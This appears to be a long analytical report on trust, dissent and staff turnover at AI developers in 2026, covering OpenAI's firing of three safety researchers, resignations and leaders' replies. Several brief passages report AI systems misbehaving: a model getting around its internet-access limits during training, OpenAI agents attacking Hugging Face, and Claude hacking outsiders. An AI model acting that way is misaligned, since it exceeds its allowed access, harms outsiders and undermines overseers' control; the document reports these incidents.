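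Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on monitoring the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, which people can read for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, the two had led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to do this. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing more powerful designs in which models would write out less of their reasoning.

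Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* investigation, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and some colleagues then wrote a similar proposal, and he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

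On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak and, according to Balesni, its investigators suspected Greenblatt. They asked Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

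Each researcher reports having heard a different reason:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unapproved channels | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, so talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
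| Jasmine Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

On 8 October, the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, denying that they were the source of the leak and saying they had acted within OpenAI's norms at the time. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its researchers talk openly with outside colleagues, and set clear rules for such contacts. In their own posts, Korbak said he believed OpenAI had dismissed him for his warnings about monitoring, and Balesni wrote that all three had put safety above the company's near-term interests.

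OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied that raising concerns had contributed to the dismissals and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It would not give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also said that using Signal broke the rules but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

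### Were the reasons a pretext?

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that three different weak reasons, given in simultaneous meetings, looked like excuses. All three researchers had also recently alarmed the public or annoyed some of their managers. Korbak, for example, had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

The leak inquiry could innocently explain the timing, since OpenAI would naturally question people who were in contact with its main suspect. OpenAI's model designs are also among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic does not let its staff share model designs with METR, although it has given METR's people access much like an employee's. OpenAI had particular reason to be suspicious that autumn, because police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meetings.

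Some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from the dismissed researchers themselves. They wrote in their letter that, until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that this was part of what made OpenAI special. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Since OpenAI had tolerated such posts, it probably did not dismiss him merely for disagreeing. But it may have become less tolerant after a summer of bad publicity, or it may have objected to where he took his concerns.

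The firings may also have been a mistake. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni's half-hopeful suggestion that they resulted from "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If so, OpenAI was wrong about the breach, and the researchers have misread its motive.

The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right, but OpenAI's handling of the dismissals is easier to judge. Privacy is a good reason not to publish accusations against former employees, but it does not explain why the company would withhold a written account from the employees themselves, as all three say it did. Without one, they could not correct a mistake. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, and OpenAI looked worse when he made this public. thezvi points out that the company may have learned the wrong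 lesson from this.

Calling the three researchers whistleblowers probably would not help them in court. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, as saying that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell private organisations or the press. Bullock thinks this is probably right, but adds that a lawful dismissal can still be wrong.

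### How an unexplained dismissal affects colleagues

Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and the colleagues are anonymous. But people can have these fears even if they mostly believe their company.

Suppose a researcher would lose $1 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the three mishandled secrets and a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI punished them for talking to outsiders. If the company does punish people for this, she thinks a frank talk with an auditor would carry a 10 per cent risk of dismissal. Her expected loss from the talk is then 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $20,000, and she gains nothing from it herself. She may decide to answer the auditor's questions briefly and volunteer nothing.

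A clear rule would help a staff member more than reassurance would. If OpenAI wrote down what staff may tell auditors and through which channels, she could follow the rule and face almost no risk. Without one, a cautious person avoids saying anything that might be forbidden. thezvi therefore treats the researchers' request for written rules as an important early test of OpenAI's good faith. The company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but saying so didn't require it to do anything.

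Trust is also associated with respectful treatment, and Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Colleagues who heard about this learned how OpenAI treats people it has stopped trusting, and most of them had no way to know whether he deserved it. In 2023, the board had dismissed Altman without giving examples of what he had done wrong, and the staff rejected the decision. The three researchers had no comparable support, and thezvi noted that current employees had not commented publicly.

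Employees' silence would also weaken the outside audits that OpenAI had promised. Wang worried that they would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Auditors can read logs and documents on their own, but they may not know which of thousands of files to open unless an employee tells them.

### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after the dismissals, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at the company for three and a half years. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

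Robinson mainly criticised the leaders' judgement, whereas Leike and Hilton had accused them of neglecting or breaking promises. OpenAI releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this makes regular failures inevitable and that they grow as the models become more capable. Mint quotes his view that the approach starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wrote that people who had succeeded through extreme confidence now needed a humility that did not come naturally to them.

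One of his examples was a safeguard that failed when a model got around its limits on internet access during training. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that the monitoring system should have stopped the model automatically but only alerted staff.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also wanted them to use safety experts from other fields, and to hold off building much more capable models until they had developed better ways of ensuring that models behave well when nobody is watching. These proposals are close to the ideal of the high-reliability organisation.

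OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It was also expanding its monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, and before any customer could use the model, which gives its reply some support. The training pauses are a weaker answer to Robinson, because OpenAI ordered them after its agents had done something wrong, which is the pattern he objected to.

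Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that some dangers appear only in use. Aviation itself became safe partly by learning from crashes. Robinson's argument is strongest where one failure could do too much damage for anyone to learn from it in time, so he and OpenAI disagree partly about how near such failures are. Employees can disagree with their leaders about this without thinking them dishonest, but they may still be unwilling to rely on them, because trust depends on ability as well as honesty.

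### The limits of testimony from people who left

Many of OpenAI's critics spoke after leaving, so they are not a fair sample of its safety staff. If five of a company's 100 safety researchers resign in protest, the public hears five complaints, whether those five were the only unhappy ones or 45 others were also unhappy but could not afford to resign. The public therefore cannot tell from the complaints alone whether a dispute is small or the loss of trust is widespread.

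Some of the letters and court filings share signatories. According to Fortune, Kokotajlo and Hilton signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, then a brief in Musk's lawsuit and the letter to the attorneys general in 2025. Their persistence suggests they are sincere, but counting each document as separate evidence would overstate how many people agreed with them.

Some critics also stood to gain from attention, or had professional help in getting it. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign his exit agreement. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have misjudged the company.

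Former employees know best what happened to them. Leike could say whether his team got the computing power it asked for, and Korbak could report what his managers told him. But neither could know what the managers were thinking, and most of the critics were not present when executives decided whether to launch despite a warning. Critics also have less reason to mention warnings that OpenAI acted on, and the press rarely reports hazards that a company quietly fixes. The critics' accounts therefore can't show what proportion of warnings the leaders ignored.

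Current employees could fill some of these gaps, but their shares and their jobs give them reasons to defend the company or say nothing. Records of individual cases would be more useful. The members of Congress asked OpenAI in their letter of 29 October what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to outside safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. Full answers would let outsiders check whether OpenAI had treated its critics more harshly than other employees who broke the same rules.

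## Leadership and dissent at Anthropic and other AI developers

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading developers. Much less is publicly known about disputes at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and the record includes nothing comparable to the testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Most of what outsiders know comes from the leaders' own statements, press reports and two resignations in 2026.

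Anthropic has also had trouble with exit agreements, though milder than OpenAI's. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some departing employees had signed agreements not to criticise the company. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Until then, it was as hard as it had been at OpenAI to tell whether former staff were silent because they had no concerns or because they had signed an agreement.

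### How Anthropic's leaders speak to staff

Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spent a third or more of his time on the company's culture. He said he talked to the whole staff about every two weeks and wanted a reputation for telling them the truth, including about problems. This is a self-report, so it has the same weakness as the questionnaires in which managers rated their own approachability.

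One of his internal messages leaked soon afterwards. During a dispute with the US Department of War over military uses of AI, he had told staff on Slack that OpenAI's agreement with the department was mostly "safety theater". He apologised after the leak. The message suggests that he really is blunt with his staff, though criticising a competitor takes less courage than admitting Anthropic's own faults. thezvi observed in *AI #159* that memos to 2,000 people leak, and a chief executive who expects leaks has a reason to tell staff less.

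Amodei also writes that many new recruits join because of a responsible practice Anthropic is known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Those companies then take more interest in it. thezvi likes the method but worries that candidates who want to show they fit the culture will name a safety practice that did not really influence them.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic tests for that fit by having an employee give every candidate a culture interview. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. A source told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees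 are joining for the right reasons.

The candidates who answer the question badly are mainly those who are unprepared or unusually frank. Some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and someone who cares mostly about money can learn the right answer as easily as anyone else. If the interviewer did mark down the applicant who answered honestly, they penalised the frankness that a safety team needs. But the question may be useful later, because an employee who proposes an expensive delay can remind managers that Anthropic raised the possibility in the interview.

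The blogger thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that he can tell the difference when he talks to its technical staff. He has also met employees who expect to muddle through because they think Anthropic is better run than its rivals. His impressions come from the people who choose to talk to him, so they can't show how common either attitude is.

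### The resignations of Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, during what Memorandum's *AI's Safety Brain Drain* describes as a concentrated week of departures from AI companies. In a letter he posted on X, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation.

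Sharma did not say which decisions he had in mind. He may have watched leaders override a safety finding, or felt the discomfort many people feel when working under pressure. Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI was easier to check.

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September with a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

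Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and gave a different reason for each. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his view that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first despite the risk. If he is right, explaining the danger better might change some minds at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic, where people already accept it.

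He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules, and said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about what would come next, because he believed companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought there was sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing ahead. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said publicly what AI researchers discuss in private.

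Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and a pretraining researcher would not necessarily see how executives decide on a release. His remark that he had seen no corners cut is therefore weak evidence that nobody cut any. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which suggests he was sincere, although he still owns shares in OpenAI.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, said the resignation looked like a set-up. Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Musk offered no evidence, but also that Coxon had drafted the posts with a friend and asked other people to share them. This helps explain why the posts spread so quickly, but it has little bearing on whether Coxon described Anthropic accurately. People who still worked there said his description was accurate.

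### How Anthropic's staff and chief executive replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, also backed Coxon.

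Hubinger and Marks posted under their own names, whereas some of the current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 withheld theirs. This is some evidence of psychological safety at Anthropic. However, Hubinger and Marks are senior and were agreeing with fears that their chief executive had expressed for years. Hubinger was not opposing any particular launch, and he added that he thought the risk from present models was low. Anthropic made the same judgement in its risk report, which METR has since reviewed.

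Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic until he left for METR shortly before Coxon resigned. He wrote that the company had been great to him, but he also told NBC News that the industry's incentives make it extremely difficult even for people who care about the risks to put safety first. Since he had no apparent grievance against Anthropic, his criticism is harder to dismiss as resentment.

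Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after the resignation. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that he told CNN the following day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry as a whole, not Anthropic. But Coxon's first post had named both of his employers and said neither was acting responsibly. Coxon may have praised Anthropic elsewhere, but Amodei's summary left out Coxon's harshest criticism of the company.

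Amodei conceded more in an interview that weekend. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. Coxon had similarly complained that executives softened their language for the press but admitted their fear in private.

Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only one of his three steps that Anthropic promised to take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators would have access much like an employee's, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Infobae considers this a serious measure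 but points out that letting others check the company's work does not slow it down.

### Does it help when leaders agree with their critics?

Some observers took the replies as a sign of honesty. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, argues that they show a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to think the risk is real but nobody believes they can stop alone. On this reading, Hubinger found the argument for staying good enough to keep working and said openly how bad the situation was. Such openness should help a safety team, because researchers whose leaders have publicly admitted they have no plan do not have to pretend to have one and are less likely to look disloyal when they report a bad result.

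The blogger paddo (2026) takes the opposite view in *I Agree With Jacob*. He argues that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and then restated the reasoning that had made Coxon leave, so that agreeing "cost nothing and changed nothing". Critics can try to disprove a leader's denial of a danger, but when the leader agrees with them, they have little left to argue about except what to do, which the leader still decides. Staff may feel heard and stop pressing, as the researcher with the warm but evasive manager might.

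The agreement itself cannot settle which reading is right, because sincere leaders and those who only want to calm their critics could both express it. Other evidence could distinguish them:

| Evidence | If candour improves decisions | If agreement absorbs criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Internal plans before and after a warning | Some dates, budgets or limits change | Plans stay much the same |
| Objections to one particular launch | Leaders take them as seriously as general fears | Leaders welcome general fears but discourage these |
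| Critics who stay | They gain influence over decisions | They keep their jobs and can speak, but have no say |
| Later warnings | Staff bring more of them, and earlier | Staff stop bringing them, or leave |

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model counts against paddo's conclusion that nothing changed, since the delay went well beyond what Amodei had promised in September to do alone. But the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the debate over new laws could also explain the delay, so Coxon and Hubinger may not have caused it. Dated internal plans would help settle this, because the resignation made no difference if Anthropic had already scheduled the delay in August.

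The public knows least about objections to particular launches. It is safer to tell colleagues that superintelligence might kill everyone than to tell the head of research that a model should not ship on schedule, because the first opinion doesn't require anyone to change a plan. Staff at a company could therefore talk freely about extinction while its testers keep quiet about a doubtful result.

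Amodei has also written that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He does not say what evidence would convince the company or who would judge it. Anthropic's scaling policy came closer to the kind of rule set in advance that Kroll and colleagues recommend, until the company removed the policy's commitment to pause.

### Trust based on a shared mission

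Many people at Anthropic trust its leaders partly because they believe everyone there wants the same thing. Colquitt, LePine and colleagues found that a similar feeling supported trust among firefighters during routine tasks but not during dangerous ones, where integrity mattered. If this carries over to AI developers, a shared mission would help people work together from day to day but would be a poor substitute for leaders who keep their word when doing so is expensive.

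A mission can make it easier to speak up. When a researcher and her manager both say they want AI to go well, she can present an objection as a way to serve their shared goal. The mission also gives her a standard that leaders have publicly accepted, so she does not have to argue that safety matters before arguing that a test went badly.

But a mission can also lead people to excuse their own company. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and a 10 per cent chance if a rival does. She thinks a month's delay would make the rival 10 percentage points more likely to be first, so she estimates that the delay adds 0.1 × (10 − 5), or 0.5 percentage points of risk. If the extra month would allow testing that removes only 0.2 points, she concludes that skipping the tests is the responsible choice.

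The conclusion depends on how careless she thinks the rival is. If the rival's chance of disaster is 6 per cent, the delay adds only 0.1 points and the tests are worth doing. She probably knows little about the rival's precautions, and most of what she hears comes from colleagues who share her distrust. Coxon's remark about excessive paranoia matters here because an exaggerated opinion of other companies' faults could persuade conscientious people to accept risks they would otherwise reject.

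Amodei acknowledges part of the problem. He writes that Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it is in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The argument is coherent, but staff would struggle to tell when it had become an excuse, because almost any decision to move faster could be defended as a way of keeping that influence.

In the autumn, Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for the advocacy group Encode, made a related criticism, listing ways Anthropic had acted against its stated aims. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list, which includes a comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

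In reply, Amodei agreed that Anthropic had made mistakes but argued that its costly choices outweighed them. For example, the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Its filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate work that competitors use this to win customers.

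Amodei answered Calvin's harsh criticism in detail and thanked him for his work, which is a good sign in a chief executive. But Calvin does not work for Amodei, so staff learn less from the exchange than they would from a similar reply to an employee. Both men also chose which decisions to list. A fairer test would compare what safety staff recommended with what leaders did for every major release over a year.

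### The staff letters on military use

In February 2026, the Department of War was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees at Google and OpenAI then wrote an open letter supporting Anthropic. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI by the evening of 26 February. More than 100 Google employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking for similar limits.

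The open letter accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making them fear that one of them would give in. It said this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". Leaders at AI developers often argue that they can't keep to a limit alone, and staff at two companies tried to show their leaders that they would not be alone. The organisers checked that signatories worked at the companies but let them remain anonymous, which some did, presumably because they saw a risk in signing.

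The letter's signatories made up less than 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's workforce and at least 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's. Employees who did not sign may still have agreed with it, since most do not work on military contracts and the count covered only the letter's early days. Despite the letter, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days. Its leaders said the agreement included similar limits, but Amodei's "safety theater" message shows that he put little trust in this claim.

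Google's staff had more success in 2018. After thousands of them protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, less than seven years later. The employees who signed in 2026 were therefore partly asking their leaders to restore it, and newer colleagues had recently seen that the company could withdraw a concession to staff.

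### What the public knows about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, though he said the company had acted responsibly. Josh Engels, who did safety research at Google DeepMind, left for METR in August 2026. He told NBC News that there were no adults in the room, and that people were doing their best but nobody was coming to save us. He was describing the danger AI poses in general, so his remark is weak evidence of how DeepMind's managers respond to a warning.

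According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal to pace AI development. His support raises the same question as Amodei's agreement with Coxon, but there is even less evidence to answer it because few people have publicly described how DeepMind decides whether to release a model.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that a team had "fudged a little bit" the published test results of the company's Llama 4 model. He said Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined their whole organisation within Meta. LeCun had left to start his own company and may not be impartial. If LeCun's account is right, Zuckerberg punished misleading results, which could encourage honesty, but he also punished people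 who had done nothing wrong. Someone who notices a colleague's misleading figures might then hesitate to report them, because the whole team could be punished.

Benjamin De Kraker resigned from xAI in February 2025 after publishing a post that ranked the company's forthcoming Grok 3 model below some of OpenAI's models for coding. He said xAI had told him to delete the post or lose his job. A company may reasonably object when an employee discusses an unreleased product, but an employee who saw this would think carefully before criticising a model, including over safety.

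Musk's public remarks in September 2026 gave xAI's staff mixed evidence about his views on dissent. He called Coxon's resignation a set-up, then answered Amodei's essay three days later with "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk did not endorse any specific policy. Coxon and Amodei had described much the same danger, so an xAI researcher who shared their fears could infer that Musk might accept the argument but still suspect the motives of an employee who resigned over it.

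The lack of public complaints from these three companies is not evidence that their staff trust their leaders. A company with few safety staff has few people who could complain. A company with 200 safety researchers has 20 potential critics if a tenth of them are unhappy, while a company with ten has only five even if half are. Employees may also stay silent because they are afraid or have signed confidentiality agreements, and people who worry about safety may never have applied to work there. Journalists also have more sources at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a dispute at Meta or xAI may be less likely to reach the public.

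## Staff turnover and what it does to trust

People who resign can explain why they left, but not how their departure affects the colleagues who stay. Researchers who study turnover, the rate at which people leave an organisation, have mostly measured how it relates to results such as sales and quality.

### Turnover and performance in other industries

On average, the correlation between staff turnover and an organisation's performance is close to zero. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found a corrected correlation of −0.03. The correlation was −0.08 for turnover among managers and −0.12 for measures of quality and safety. Even a correlation of −0.12 means that turnover and those measures share only about 1.4 per cent of their variance. Because the −0.12 figure combines quality with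 safety, it can't show what turnover does to accidents alone.

*Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) later drew on 159 studies. Turnover's correlation with overall performance was again tiny, at −0.04, but its correlation with innovation was −0.23, or about 5 per cent of shared variance. The innovation figure is probably the better guide to research groups, where much of what people know is not written down. The review found no significant relationship between past performance and turnover, so it gives no clear evidence that companies lose staff because they are failing.

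Hancock, Allen and Soelberg also tested whether moderate turnover is best, since leavers make room for better recruits and new ideas. They found a tiny effect (0.004), which they took as a sign that it is, but the effect's positive sign would normally mean that the harm levels off as turnover rises.

Groups that thought well of their managers lost slightly fewer people (correlation −0.09), as did groups that felt fairly treated (−0.08). Dirks and Ferrin found a much stronger correlation, −0.40, between trusting a leader and thinking about quitting. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first two are for groups and the third is for individuals. Still, they suggest that many people who distrust their boss think about leaving but stay, so a company with few departures may still have a lot of distrust.

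The figure for managers is the nearest these reviews come to measuring how a leader's departure affects those who stay. In some cases, colleagues follow the leader out. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, resigned in October 2024, and the company closed his team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, left the next month. She told colleagues that after his departure and the team's closure, she could pursue the company's mission better from outside. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-modelling system AlphaFold, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026. Two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

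### What a departure takes away

A researcher whose manager ordered a second test when she last brought a doubtful result has some idea what will happen when she brings the next one. If that manager leaves, she has to judge the new one from what colleagues tell her, and under Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model it will take her longer to find out whether the new manager cares about her.

Working relationships end at a higher rate than staff leave, because a relationship ends when either person leaves. If 20 per cent of staff leave in a year, independently of one another, the chance that a researcher and her manager both stay is 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). At 50 per cent turnover, it is 25 per cent. A warning that passes from a researcher through her manager to an executive depends on three people. The chance that all three stay is 51 per cent at 20 per cent turnover and 12.5 per cent at 50 per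 cent turnover.

Growth has a similar effect. If a company with 100 researchers loses 20 per cent of its staff in a year and also doubles its headcount, 64 of the original researcher-manager pairs remain. The company now has 200 researchers, so only 32 per cent of them have the manager they had a year ago.

| Annual turnover | Original pairs still together after a year | Researchers with the same manager as a year ago, if headcount also doubles |
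|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

If a company doubles in size without losing anyone, the share of its researchers who have a familiar manager falls as much as it would with turnover of about 29 per cent and no growth.

People do not leave independently of one another. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg found a correlation of 0.35 between turnover and other changes in staff, such as transfers and dismissals. They suggest that turnover is contagious because people who see colleagues find better jobs realise they could too, and because those who stay have more work. A reorganisation could also cause both transfers and resignations.

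If researchers always left with their managers, turnover of 20 per cent would break up only 20 per cent of researcher-manager pairs. But the company would lose whole teams, and nobody would remain to tell newcomers how those teams had handled past warnings.

Dirks and Ferrin found that trust hardly varies with the length of a relationship, so two people who keep working together do not necessarily trust each other. Long-standing colleagues at least have better evidence for their opinions of each other, good or bad.

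Turnover also removes people who remember past hazards and promises. Someone who joins a testing team after the usual testing time has shrunk from three weeks to two will probably think two weeks is normal, which makes the drift Rasmussen described harder to notice. Good records would help, but they don't always exist or reach the people who need them. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former employee who, while at OpenAI, "could never really tell what we had promised", or whether anyone had done it.

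Staff who stay also draw conclusions from why their colleagues left. A resignation that costs someone a lot of money, as Kokotajlo expected his to, is better evidence of a problem than a move to a rival that pays more. Most departures are harder to interpret. Current and former Google DeepMind staff told Nolan that recent exits had several causes, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

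*Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987), a meta-analysis of 24 studies, found a correlation of −0.28 between job performance and turnover, so weaker performers in ordinary workplaces were more likely to leave. But a safety researcher who leaves out of worry may be very good at the job.

When worried people leave first, later surveys show more trust in leaders. Suppose 100 researchers rate their trust in the company's leaders from 1 to 5. Twenty are worried and answer 2, and the other 80 answer 4, so the average is 3.6. If 15 of the worried researchers resign, the average rises to 3.9, although nobody has changed their mind. A company could check for this by comparing the earlier answers of people who left and people who stayed.

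### How many people leave AI developers

The most quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analysed LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

News reports differ on whom the 80 per cent covers. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes the group as people hired between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's own description. Fortune (2025) describes it as employees hired over the last two years. A high retention rate would be much easier to reach on Fortune's definition, because someone who joined last month would count as retained.

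If the risk of leaving is the same each year, OpenAI lost about 18 per cent of these recruits a year and Anthropic about 11 per cent. At those rates, 67 per cent of researcher-manager pairs would last a year at OpenAI and 80 per cent at Anthropic. These percentages match the two-year figures for individuals because one person staying for two years is as likely as two people each staying for one. But SignalFire's figures cover all employees, and safety staff or managers may leave at different rates.

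SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. If these are ratios of the numbers who moved, they depend partly on company size. When companies of 4,000 and 1,000 people each lose 2 per cent of their staff to the other, 80 people move one way and 20 the other, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though people at both are equally likely to leave. SignalFire said it had expected some imbalance because DeepMind was larger and its staff had been there longer.

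Other rankings use the number of people hired for each person who leaves. By that measure, Meta came first among big technology companies, with two engineers joining for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Yet Meta had the lowest of the four retention rates that SignalFire published three months earlier. Semafor notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were too small and new for anyone to assess their retention easily.

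The newest figures, which Nolan reported in August 2026, come from the British firm Zeki Data and also compare hires with departures. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios do not measure retention. A company of 1,000 that loses 200 people and hires 1,140 has a ratio of 5.7, while a company of the same size that loses 50 and hires 100 has a ratio of 2, even though it kept more of its staff.

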